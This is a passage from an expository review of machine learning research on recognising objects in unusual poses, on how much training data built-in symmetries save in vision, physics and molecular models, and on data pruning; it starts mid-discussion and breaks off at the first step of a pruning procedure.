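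EfficientNet-L2, the convolutional network trained on JFT-300M's pictures with predicted labels, had the smallest drop, 14.5 points. It beat the networks that Singh and colleagues had trained on twelve times as many pictures. Abbas and Deny suggest data augmentation as a possible reason, because EfficientNet-L2's training included rotated and slanted copies of each picture, while Singh and colleagues used only crops and mirror images. Network size also mattered. A smaller EfficientNet, with 66 million parameters instead of 480 million, was trained on the same 300 million pictures but did no better than many networks trained on much smaller datasets.

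Training on rotated copies of flat pictures has limits, however. The EfficientNets were very robust when the whole picture turned, but they still lost accuracy when the object turned in front of an upright background, or turned in depth so that different surfaces came into view. All the networks were weakest when an object had turned 90 degrees in depth. To augment a photograph of a bus with a view of its underside, engineers would need a 3D model of the bus, and Abbas and Deny note that no sufficiently large collection of good 3D models existed.

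Some errors were excusable, because a jeep seen from below could be almost any car and a hammerhead shark is hard to identify when its head is hidden. EfficientNet-L2 also made inexcusable errors, such as labelling a tank as a shield and a cannon as a harp. It did recognise a forklift in every orientation.

### Turning and shrinking at once

Abbas and Deny then combined transformations. Turning an object around all three axes at once lowered accuracy by 6 to 16.5 points more than turning it around one. When the objects were also smaller, accuracy was 24.5 to 78.2 points lower than on upright objects, and the best network was right about 75% of the time.

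Multiplying a network's accuracies under each separate transformation predicted most of these scores. For example, a network that is right on 90% of turned objects and 80% of shrunken ones should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of objects that are both. By the same rule, a network that was 90% accurate under each of five independent transformations would be only 59% accurate under all five.

This is a milder problem than the combinatorial explosion in Perin and Deny's theory, where the training set has to cover the combinations themselves. Under the multiplication rule, a network that recognised 99% of turned objects and 99% of shrunken ones would recognise 98% of objects that were both, without special training on the combination. The rule describes errors in finished networks, though, not how many images a network needed to handle either transformation well.

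The drop was also much smaller on real photographs. Abbas and Deny used about 10,000 images from CO3D, a collection of videos filmed by people walking around everyday objects. Accuracy was 5.2 points lower on average than on new photographs of the same categories in ordinary views. Four networks trained on very large datasets, including two versions of CLIP, did almost equally well on both. Large datasets therefore seem to have nearly closed the gap for the views that people commonly have of objects. The result doesn't cover less common views, since someone walking around a parked bicycle, for example, never sees it from below.

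### People with two seconds and with a twenty-fifth of one

Abbas and Deny judged by eye that people would have avoided many of the errors. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They used 3D models from 51 ImageNet categories, without any background, and generated 180 random rotations of each. For each object, they chose one rotated pose that EfficientNet-L2 recognised and, where there was one, another that it did not. Together with the upright views, this made 147 pictures.

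For each picture, people and models chose between two labels, such as "stretcher" and "matchstick". Ollikka and colleagues took the wrong labels from EfficientNet-L2's guesses and left that network out of the comparison. The 24 participants saw each picture for either 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by half a second of flickering noise that cut short further processing. Later they saw the same pictures with no time limit, and took two seconds on average.

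| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Best of the five (pretrained on IG-3.6B) | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

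The networks' 67.1% is only 17 points above the 50% that guessing would score. The choice of pictures exaggerates the gap between networks and people, because EfficientNet-L2 had already misidentified nearly half of the rotated ones, and other networks tend to make the same mistakes. On the rotated pictures that EfficientNet-L2 had recognised, the five networks averaged 80% and people were still almost perfect.

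People who saw each image for 40 milliseconds scored about as well as the networks but made different mistakes. After correcting for chance agreement, Ollikka and colleagues found that the networks' errors matched one another much more than they matched people's. The networks seemed to rely on details. They labelled the stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while people saw that the overall shape was wrong for a matchstick. People with little viewing time had trouble with a jellyfish that looked like a lampshade, but the networks identified it correctly, probably from the pattern on its body.

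The effect of time means that people's robustness comes partly from extra processing while they look at a hard picture, and not only from what they have already learned. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain may accumulate evidence from a noisy signal, or pass information back and forth between visual areas, which other studies found to begin after about 80 milliseconds. Eye movements probably start too late to explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds. The vision networks in the test pass each image through their layers once, in a fixed number of steps, so a longer look would not help them. Some of the gap may therefore come from too little computation during recognition, which more training images would not directly fix.

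*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) describes a method that does extra computation before recognising a picture. It searches for the version of the picture that existing models rate as most typical, much as a person might mentally turn an upside-down photograph, and then recognises that version. The method made models such as CLIP more robust without special training or a new architecture.

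Ollikka and colleagues offer several explanations for Gemini's score. A vision-language model receives the two labels together with the picture, so it may be able to use them to reinterpret the picture, as a person can. Google may have trained Gemini on more pictures, or on more rotated objects. The 3D models were also available online, so Gemini may have been trained on them. Google has published too little about the training data to decide between these explanations.

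The two studies also disagree about the effect of dataset size. Ollikka and colleagues saw no effect among their five networks, whose pretraining sets ranged from about one million to 3.6 billion images, but Abbas and Deny saw a clear one. Abbas and Deny's study is the better guide because it tested 38 networks on nearly 300 times as many rotated pictures, while Ollikka and colleagues had picked networks that were already among the most robust. But the networks in both studies differed in design and training recipe as well as in data, so neither study isolates the effect of the extra images.

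### Measuring equivariance directly

Accuracy on turned objects is an indirect sign of whether a network has learned a symmetry. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) measured the symmetry directly in 410 image classifiers. The method moves a picture by a tiny amount and measures how fast the network's output changes. If a shift of a hundredth of a pixel changes the score for "chair" from 5.000 to 5.002, the score is changing at 0.2 per pixel. The Lie derivative is the limit of this rate as the shift shrinks to zero. When the output is itself an image, the method moves it back by the same amount before measuring the change, since an equivariant output should have moved with the input. Gruver and colleagues averaged the squared rates over many pictures, so a network that respects the symmetry exactly scores zero. They did the same for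 rotation and for shearing, which slants the picture.

More accurate networks had lower equivariance error, whatever their design. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant to shifts than vision transformers, although convolutional filters are designed to provide this property. The reason is aliasing, the effect that made the 9 disappear in the row 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0. Gruver and colleagues measured each layer's contribution to the error and traced much of it to components that both kinds of network share.

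Engineers can reduce aliasing by blurring the responses before discarding any, a method called Blur-Pool. Suppose each response becomes half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The row with the 9 in third place becomes 0, 2.25, 4.5, 2.25, 0, 0, and keeping the first, third and fifth responses leaves 0, 4.5, 0. If the 9 moves to fourth place, the network keeps 0, 2.25, 2.25. The total is 4.5 both times, so the signal is not lost when the 9 moves.

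Blur-Pool lowered the equivariance error of a standard convolutional network, but in other networks a larger model, a larger dataset or a better training recipe lowered it by more. Some of the better recipes blended images together, which has no obvious connection to shifts. These comparisons involved different families of networks, so they show only roughly how much each change helps.

The networks were less equivariant on test pictures than on their training pictures, and even less so on medical images of tissue and retinas, which look very different from ImageNet pictures. Convolutional networks and transformers had similar gaps. This is what one would expect if much of the equivariance comes from the training examples, because a built-in rule would hold for any picture.

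Gruver and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on handwritten digits rotated to random angles. It got 1.14% of the test digits wrong, while networks with built-in rotation symmetry got between 0.68% and 2.28% wrong. The transformer had trained on every digit at every angle, so unlike Perin and Deny's networks, it did not need to apply what it learned about rotating one digit to another. Gruver and colleagues' measure also covers only slight movements of a flat picture, so a network could score well on it and still misclassify an upside-down bus.

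### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

Most tests of newer models measure whether a model can judge an object's pose, which is a different skill from naming the object in any pose. A model with perfectly pose-invariant representations would name a chair at any angle but could not determine which way it was facing.

Vision-language models do badly at judging poses. In *RotBench* (2025), most could tell when a photograph was the right way up, but none, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could reliably tell a 90-degree turn from a 270-degree one. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of views of the same object. Their average accuracy was 87.8% at telling whether the object had turned, but 40.5% at telling whether the turn was small, medium or large, against 33.3% for guessing and 88.9% for people. GPT-5.4 did best on the second task, at 53.1%.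 In three models examined more closely, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal representations judged the size of the turn better than the model's own answers did, so their answers left part of that information unused. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) likewise used the internal representations of large vision models to tell a turned object from its mirror image.

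Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested naming more directly in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*. They had 21 vision-language models identify objects from 90 categories while varying the angle, position or size. The best model, GPT-4o, was right about 30% of the time in all three cases. These low, similar scores suggest that something other than pose made the task hard.

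The newest general tests show that vision remains a weak point for models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, and most of these were misjudged positions, directions or paths, or miscounted objects. The test has no category for objects in unusual poses, so it doesn't show how often pose causes errors.

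Kelly and colleagues provide some evidence on whether extra thinking time helps models as it helps people. They counted how often a model answered all four versions of a question correctly on four tries each. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high improved this score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Reasoning longer in words seems to be a poor substitute for whatever people do when they look for longer.

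### More images or more views

The number of images may matter less than whether they show the same thing from several sides. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) showed people and networks two views of one object and a view of a different one, and asked them to pick the odd one out. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, people scored 78.9. DINOv2, a large network trained on separate images, scored 28.5. VGGT, which takes DINOv2's output and learns from sets of pictures of the same scene to predict depth and camera position, scored 83.0. VGGT has no built-in rules about objects or geometry. Its training task resembles the test, since both involve matching the same surface across views, and the experiment did not test whether the networks could name objects. Still, the result shows that a general-purpose transformer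 can learn to handle changes of viewpoint from suitable data.

Comparisons between networks trained on single images also suggest that the number of training images alone does not determine how well a network handles changes in viewpoint. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found DINOv3 the most stable across viewpoints and SigLIP 2 much less stable, although DINOv3 learned from about a sixth as many images. A likely reason is that DINO is trained to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture, while SigLIP 2 learns from captions, which rarely depend on the viewing angle.

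Adding more web photographs may therefore do little for rare poses, because photographers favour the same few views. *Every9D-22M* (2026), a dataset of everyday objects with known orientations, was built to cover more viewpoints. Models trained on a wider range of viewpoints did worse on an ImageNet-based test of orientation, where guessing the usual angle often scores well, so poor performance on rare poses can go unnoticed on a standard test.

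Training at larger scale has made networks more robust to the views that people commonly photograph and to small movements of the picture. Together with better augmentation, it has also roughly halved the accuracy lost on unusual poses, compared with the average network in Abbas and Deny's test. The typical vision network is still less reliable than a person who has two seconds to look. We also can't tell whether large networks learned a general rule about rotated objects or saw similar poses in training, because nobody outside Google and Meta can count how many images of, say, upside-down buses JFT-300M and IG-3.6B contain. The only direct test of transfer here is old and small. Alcorn and colleagues added unusual poses of their 30 objects to a network's training data, and the network still did not generalise well to other objects of the same categories.

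## Does building a symmetry into the network reduce the data it needs?

Building a symmetry into a network reduces the data it needs if the symmetry holds exactly for the task. Theorists have proved this for simple learners, and researchers have measured it in networks that predict collisions between objects and forces between atoms. An ordinary network can often do as well with the same examples if it trains for longer on transformed copies of them. There is less evidence for photographs, because most of their symmetries are only approximate.

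### What the theorems promise

Kernel regression, which Perin and Deny used to explain why networks fail on missing poses, is simple enough for theorists to calculate what a built-in symmetry is worth. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, did this for a version that also penalises complicated solutions. They built the symmetry in by choosing a kernel that gives every transformed version of an input the same similarity scores. The error, beyond what noise makes unavoidable, then shrinks as

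error ∝ (σ²*V* / *n*)^(*s* / (*s* + *d*/2))

Here *n* is the number of examples, σ² is the amount of noise in the labels, and *s* measures how smooth the target function is. *V* and *d* are the volume and dimension of the input space when all versions of one input count as a single point. The whole exponent is the data exponent β.

A finite group, such as the four quarter turns, leaves *d* unchanged and divides *V* by the group's size, which has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by that size. A continuous group, such as all rotations, can also lower *d*. That raises the exponent, so the saving grows with the amount of data.

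Suppose the input is three points on a globe and the answer depends only on their positions relative to one another. Each point has a latitude and a longitude, which makes six numbers in total, so *d* is 6. If *s* is also 6, the exponent is 6/9, or about 0.67.

- There are six orders in which to list the points, and the order does not affect the answer. A kernel with this symmetry learns as much from 1,000 examples as an ordinary kernel does from 6,000, and its error is 6^0.67, or 3.3, times lower.
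- Turning the globe does not affect the answer either. Three numbers describe a rotation, so building in all rotations lowers *d* to 3 and raises the exponent to 6/7.5, or 0.8. Cutting the error to a hundredth then takes 316 times as many examples, instead of 1,000 times.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that no other method can beat this rate for all functions of the same kind. The theorem assumes that the target is exactly invariant and has a certain smoothness, and that the inputs fill a bounded space. Like Perin and Deny's theory, it assumes a fixed kernel, so it is only a guide for deep learning.

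Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021) proved an earlier theorem in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*. It shows that building in a finite group of symmetries reduces the data needed by a factor equal to the group's size only when the dataset is large enough. For example, suppose the target is a function of two numbers, *x* and *y*, and swapping them doesn't change its value. With few examples, a learner can fit only a simple formula, such as a polynomial of degree two. An ordinary polynomial of degree two has six coefficients to estimate, for 1, *x*, *y*, *x*², *xy* and *y*². A symmetric one has four, for 1, *x* + *y*, *xy* and *x*² + *y*², so the saving is a factor of 1.5. At degree ten the counts are 66 and 36, a factor of 1.8. The saving approaches 2, the size of the group, only as the formula becomes complicated, and fitting a complicated formula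 takes many examples.

Building in a symmetry also helps little when almost nothing else is assumed about the target function. If the only other assumption is that the function has no sudden jumps, Bietti and colleagues' analysis has the error falling as *n*^(−2/(*d* + 1)), where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the number of input dimensions. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, halving the error then takes roughly 2^392 times as much data. Building in a few rotations and mirror images divides that by eight, which makes no practical difference.

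### The saving in a small network

Researchers often cite the group-size saving but rarely measure how it grows with group size. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tried to measure this growth using networks with 1,185 parameters. The inputs were points in a flat ring, and the label depended on whether a point fell inside one of *n* evenly spaced petals. Turning the ring by one petal changes no labels, so the group has *n* rotations. Adly varied *n* from 1 to 12. The equivariant network averaged its output over all *n* rotated copies of a point. Adly counted how many examples each network needed to reach 80% accuracy.

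More petals make the task harder for any network, so Adly compared the equivariant network's data needs with those of a plain one. If the theory held exactly, doubling the number of petals would double the plain network's relative disadvantage, giving a slope of 1 on a logarithmic scale. The estimated slope was 1.28, but the more cautious of two error ranges ran from −0.63 to 1.72, and a repeat with more closely spaced dataset sizes gave −0.82. These results are too uncertain to confirm or refute the theory.

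Building the wrong symmetry into a network can increase the data it needs. One network that averaged over the wrong rotations, turning each point by 0.7 times the correct angle, needed more data than a network with no built-in symmetry. Xiao and Pennington found something similar in image recognition, where learning was most efficient when the symmetries of the network and training method matched those of the images, and much less efficient when they did not.

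### The vision transformer against the convolutional network

Vision transformers have less symmetry built in than convolutional networks. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that they performed worse than convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet, but better after pretraining on the much larger JFT-300M. Researchers often cite this result as an argument against built-in symmetry, but it is also evidence that built-in assumptions save data, because the convolutional networks did better with fewer images.

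To find out where the advantage ended, the group pretrained both kinds of network on random subsets of JFT with 9, 30 and 90 million images, and on all 300 million. They used the same training settings each time, then tested each network with a simple classifier given five labelled pictures per category. One transformer ran slightly faster than a 50-layer convolutional network. It did much worse than that network with 9 million images but better with 90 million or more. A larger pair of networks showed the same pattern. The convolutional networks' performance also levelled off sooner as the data grew.

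The transformers learned the layout of a picture, among other things, from those extra images. After training, the lists of numbers representing neighbouring patch positions were similar, and the pattern of similarities showed rows and columns. When the group supplied the two-dimensional layout by hand, a transformer scored 64.0% on the five-picture test, no better than the 64.2% it scored when it learned the layout. Without any position information, it scored 61.4%.

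The transformers needed half to a quarter as much compute as the convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy. Hybrids, which put a convolutional network in front of a transformer, were slightly better than plain transformers when compute was limited, but the difference disappeared for larger models. So the built-in assumptions helped when images or compute were limited.

Xiao and Pennington offer a partial explanation for why weakly biased networks catch up. The usual power law has a constant data exponent, but for many of the best methods they tested, the exponent rose as the dataset grew, so each further increase in data helped more. A learner can apparently use its first examples to discover regularities that make later examples more informative.

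The comparison does not isolate the effect of symmetry, because convolutional networks are also built on the assumption that nearby pixels matter most to one another, and the two families differ in many other ways. The only symmetry involved was symmetry under shifts of the image, and Gruver and colleagues found that neither family has it exactly.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) makes the broader argument against building things in. Looking back on 70 years of AI research, Sutton observes that researchers often build their knowledge into AI systems, which helps in the short term. In the long run the benefit levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back progress. He observes that breakthroughs then come from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning.

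He gives chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers plan as if the amount available to them will stay the same, he argues, and then a general method that uses far more computation overtakes theirs.

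Sutton argues that designers should not build in things such as symmetries or simple ways of thinking about space and objects. Yet he credits the success of modern vision networks to "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", which are built-in symmetries. A year later, the vision transformer dropped some of these symmetries.

Sutton's argument is more about compute than data. He accepts that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", and the crossover between convolutional networks and transformers is a good example of what he describes. The argument is weaker where data are expensive and cheaper computation cannot easily produce more of them, as in much of science.

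### AlphaFold 3 gives up its symmetry

Data is hard to collect in structural biology because scientists have to work out protein structures by experiment. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting those structures, ended with a component that tracked the position and orientation of each amino acid, the building blocks of a protein. This component was built so that rotating its input structure would rotate its output in the same way. AlphaFold 3 has no such component. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that works directly on the coordinates of the atoms, starting from random positions and removing the noise in steps. Training applies random rotations and shifts to the structures, so the network has to learn that orientation does not matter.

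The AlphaFold 3 team wanted one system for proteins, DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions, but orientations defined for amino acids are awkward to extend to arbitrary molecules. They had also seen that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's structure module had only a modest effect on accuracy. They concluded that the design needed "no invariance or equivariance with respect to global rotations and translation", and left these properties out for simplicity. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than the earlier version for protein complexes, particularly those with antibodies.

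AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading system can do without the symmetry. It doesn't show how many examples the symmetry would have saved, because much else changed at the same time. Abramson and colleagues also added structures predicted by a version of AlphaFold 2 to the training data, to stop the new network from inventing compact shapes where a protein has none. Some of AlphaFold 3's training examples therefore came from a system that had the symmetry built in.

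### Colliding objects

To measure how much data a built-in symmetry saves, an experiment should compare networks that differ in that symmetry and as little else as possible. Brehmer and colleagues designed such an experiment using simulated solid objects. In each of 400,000 short simulations, between three and ten objects fell and collided. The network received the scene at two successive moments and had to predict where every surface would be at the next. The symmetry is exact because the laws of motion stay the same when the scene and the direction of gravity are rotated together.

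The two networks compared were an ordinary transformer and one that is equivariant to rotations, shifts and mirror images. The equivariant network stores points, directions and rotations as groups of 16 numbers that transform correctly by design, and otherwise follows the usual transformer layout. Both networks kept the symmetry that ordinary transformers already have, where the order of the input tokens does not matter.

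In the first experiment, every network had the same compute budget, and the datasets ranged from 2 million to 200 billion unique tokens. Each token is one triangle on the surface of an object, and an average scene has about 5,500 of them, so the datasets held roughly 370 to 37 million scenes. The network saw each scene once in the largest dataset and at least 100,000 times in the smallest.

The equivariant transformer had lower error at every dataset size, and its advantage grew substantially as the dataset shrank. The group also trained the ordinary transformer with augmentation, applying a new rotation and shift to each example in every epoch. Augmentation made no difference when each example appeared only once, since a rotated copy of an unseen example is just another new example. But over thousands of epochs of training, it made the ordinary transformer as data-efficient as the equivariant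 one.

The second experiment removed the limit on data and varied the compute budget a thousandfold. The equivariant transformer's loss was about half the ordinary transformer's at every budget. The ordinary transformer's loss scaled as compute to the power −0.268, so it would have needed about 13 times as many operations to halve its loss (2^(1/0.268) ≈ 13).

Those are nominal operations, meaning the arithmetic that the layers require on paper. Two networks with the same nominal count could differ tenfold in running time, and the equivariant transformer was among the slow ones because its many small operations keep a graphics processor less busy. A tenfold slowdown would cancel most of a 13-fold advantage. Brehmer and colleagues argue that the nominal count is still the best guide to what well-optimised software could achieve. They also point out that their largest computing budget was about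 a millionth of what the largest language models use.

### Thirty-four million molecules

A later study, *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025), found that symmetry gave a larger advantage, which grew with scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained networks to predict the energy of a molecule and the force on each of its atoms. Chemists usually calculate these with density functional theory, which takes a lot of computing time, so a network that approximates it is useful. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it.

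The training set had 34 million molecules, and each network trained on each molecule once. All four designs pass messages between atoms, but they differ in how much geometry they handle. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted the same two-term law that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for language models. The last column shows the result of applying the halving formula to the data exponents from their fits.

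| Network | How it handles rotation | Data exponent (β) | Data needed to halve the data term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No built-in symmetry | 0.31 | 9.4 times |
| EGNN | Vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.39 | 5.9 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 4 times |
| eSEN | Higher-order quantities that turn with the molecule | 0.75 | 2.5 times |

The unconstrained network would need about 820 times as many molecules to cut the data term to an eighth, and eSEN would need 16 times as many. The ratio between the two networks' data needs therefore grows with scale, whereas a constant saving, such as the theorem gives for a finite group, would keep it fixed.

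The compute exponents followed the same order, from about 0.14 for the unconstrained network to 0.40 for eSEN. Halving the loss would take about 140 times as much compute for the unconstrained network and under 6 times as much for eSEN. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured both nominal operations and hours of processor time on identical hardware. The gap widened by both measures, so slower software does not explain the result.

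They also tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry through its loss. For every molecule, they added five randomly rotated copies to the training data and penalized wrong answers on them. The data exponent rose slightly, but the benefit from larger models shrank, and the compute exponent did not change. The extra copies made each example take six times as much compute, so with the same total compute the loss was about 28% higher than without them.

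Finally, they trained on a random 1% of the molecules for 100 epochs. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network eventually overfitted. With random rotations, it kept improving at the same rate as on fresh data, so rotated repeats were about as useful as new molecules. But eSEN also kept improving at its fresh-data rate, which was faster, and the gap between the two networks grew during training.

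### More than symmetry

Symmetry does not explain the whole range of exponents. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotation, yet their data exponents run from 0.39 to 0.75. The difference lies in how much detail about the arrangement of atoms each network can carry from one layer to the next. Raising the order of the quantities inside eSEN also improved its compute exponent, although the network was equivariant at each setting.

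The theorem for continuous groups also predicts a much smaller effect than the one measured. The molecules have about 27 atoms on average, or 81 coordinates, and removing rotations takes away only three of those dimensions. In Tahmasebi and Jegelka's formula, with a smoothness of 60 as an example, the exponent would rise from 0.60 to 0.61, whereas the measured exponent more than doubled. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note the same mismatch and think that symmetry must do something beyond reducing the number of dimensions, which no theory yet explains. Another possibility is that the gain comes from the way equivariant networks represent geometry, and not from the symmetry itself.

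The unconstrained network may also have been a weak baseline. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh could not train ordinary transformers stably on this task, and used a message-passing network that got worse when they added layers. They also did not use a form of pretraining in which a network learns to remove noise from atoms' positions. The developers of Orb, a force-field model without built-in symmetry, have used this method.

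### Why the gap widened in one study and not the other

The two studies agree that an equivariant network gains more from extra data, and disagree about what happens when the whole system grows. The reason lies in the exponent for model size. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a larger budget has to pay for both. If the error from limited model size falls with exponent α and the error from limited data with exponent β, the best division of the budget makes the two errors fall together. The total then falls with compute to the power

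γ = αβ / (α + β)

For the colliding objects, β describes training on practically unlimited data.

| Task | Network | Model size (α) | Data (β) | Compute (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colliding objects | Ordinary transformer | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Colliding objects | Equivariant transformer | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Molecules | Unconstrained | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Molecules | eSEN | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.39 |

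In both tasks, the equivariant network's data exponent is roughly twice the ordinary transformer's. For the colliding objects, its model-size exponent is much lower, so the two differences cancel in the compute exponent. For the molecules, its model-size exponent is also higher, so its compute exponent is higher.

Brehmer and colleagues suggest that extra parameters did so little for their equivariant transformer because its geometric quantities express free fall easily, so a small network already does well. They think lowering the loss further means detecting collisions precisely, which takes many more ordinary operations, and the built-in geometry helps less with this. Forces between atoms depend on fine geometric detail throughout, which may be why richer geometry kept helping with that task. Neither study tested this explanation, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh caution that the two tasks are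 not directly comparable.

The studies also tested augmentation differently. Brehmer and colleagues varied the dataset at a single compute budget, so their experiment could not have shown a gap that grows with compute.

### Transformed copies instead of a built-in rule

Augmentation works best when the augmented copies cover the whole symmetry group. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), augmenting over every orientation let an ordinary network match an equivariant one on the task, although it never became exactly symmetric. According to the paper, engineers seldom cover the whole group. They usually augment over a limited range and hope the network generalises to the rest, which a plain perceptron has no built-in way to do. The small transformers that Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained on 3D shapes did generalise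 to rotations outside the range they had seen, so the outcome depends on the network.

Two common methods make an augmented network more exactly symmetric. The first averages its answers over several transformed copies of each test input. Adly's augmented network missed the target accuracy with single inputs, but matched the equivariant network exactly when it averaged over all rotations. This match is true almost by definition, because the augmented network had also averaged its outputs over all rotations in training, so the two networks performed the same calculation. For Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's molecules, averaging at test time lowered the loss by a constant factor, and the benefit soon levelled off. The second method averages several independently trained networks. According to *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026), an infinite collection of networks trained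 with full augmentation is equivariant on average.

Some datasets already contain similar patterns in many orientations, so a network can learn rotational symmetry from them without augmentation. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) measured how far convolutional networks trained on simulations of turbulent channel flow departed from this symmetry. The departure shrank with more training samples, even without augmentation, because the swirls in a turbulent fluid already point in many directions. The effect was stronger in the middle of the channel than near its walls, where the flow presumably has a stronger preferred direction.

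*Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) suggests that building in a symmetry is still worthwhile when data and parameters are limited. The study used networks to estimate the effect of eddies too small for a fluid simulation to resolve. On the full dataset, an ordinary convolutional network came close to an augmented one. With few data and few parameters, an equivariant network beat both. Engineers work under those conditions because the network has to run at every point of the simulation, and the accurate simulations that supply its training data take a lot of computation. The symmetry did not help when the network received data from only one point at a time, probably because that was too little information for any method to do well.

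Some results favour augmentation over a built-in symmetry when data are scarce. Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2025), in *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization*, made an ordinary network equivariant by giving each atom in a molecule its own set of axes, which turn with the molecule, and having the network work in those axes. Its error fell faster with more data than that of the same kind of network trained with augmentation, but the augmented network had the lower error with little data. They report that earlier work with a different network and dataset found the same.

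Strict symmetry may also make a network harder to train. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) compared a version of PointNet that is exactly equivariant to rotation with variants whose training relaxed this constraint by adding positional encodings. On a quarter of ModelNet40, a standard set of 3D shapes in 40 categories, the strict network was 48.6% accurate and the better relaxed one 55.1%. On three quarters of it, the scores were 64.5% and 77.2%. The relaxed networks did better at all four dataset sizes, so in this case strict symmetry gave no advantage even with few examples.

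These results are more consistent with the theory than they appear, because the theorems compare learners that differ only in symmetry and that find the best solution available to them. In practice, an equivariant network also differs from a non-equivariant one in its layers, its number of useful parameters and its optimisation problem, and any of these differences can outweigh the saving in data.

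### Photographs

Colliding objects and molecules are favourable cases because designers can write down the exact symmetry in advance. Few symmetries of photographs are exact, as the back of the chair and the digits 6 and 9 illustrated, and even a shifted chair may lose a leg at the edge of the frame. Bietti and colleagues prove that building in an approximate symmetry also reduces the data needed when small deformations change the answer only slightly, which is roughly true of stretching or slanting a digit.

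There are few direct measurements on images, and not all of them count the examples a network needs. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* reports that earlier work on classifying spherical images, which cover every direction around a viewer, found that large networks with enough augmentation matched equivariant ones. *SEIS* (2026) reports that augmenting small photographs from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 categories, raised a convolutional network's equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62. That score describes the network's internal representations, so a higher score does not by itself mean that the network needed fewer photographs.

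The potential saving also depends on which pictures the network will have to recognise. Four quarter turns, each with and without a mirror image, make a group of eight, so in the ideal case, where pictures come in all eight versions, a task that needed 300 million images would need about 38 million. But nearly all photographs, including those in the usual tests, are taken the right way up. A network that never sees a sideways bus in training or testing doesn't have to learn upright and sideways buses separately, so building in rotation would mostly improve its answers on pictures that ImageNet does not contain.

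## Can better-chosen images replace a larger dataset?

Training on a carefully selected tenth or so of a pool of images can produce a better network than training on the whole pool, at least when the pool consists of unsorted web images. But selection still requires a large pool. The groups with the best results started with billions of images and chose among them using networks already trained on millions.

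### Examples that teach more than others

Under a power law, each new random example reduces the error less than the one before it. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, point out that cutting an error rate from 3% to 2% might take ten times as many examples, and conclude that many examples in a large dataset must be redundant. They asked how fast the error could fall with data pruning, which means ranking the examples by how useful they are for training and discarding the least useful.

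Suppose a learner has to find the seat height that separates chairs from bar stools, somewhere between 0 and 1 metre, and gets 1,000 labelled seats of random height. The nearest seats on either side of the cut-off will be about 2 millimetres apart, which locates the cut-off to within that distance. Doubling the number of seats to 2,000 halves the gap to about 1 millimetre, a power law with an exponent of 1. But the learner needed only the two seats nearest the cut-off, one on each side.

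Sorscher and colleagues worked out a version with many dimensions instead of one. Their learner is a single unit that multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes or no according to the sign. A "teacher" unit with fixed weights labels random inputs, and a "student" unit learns from them. Pruning then works like this:

1. Train a trial student briefly on all the examples.
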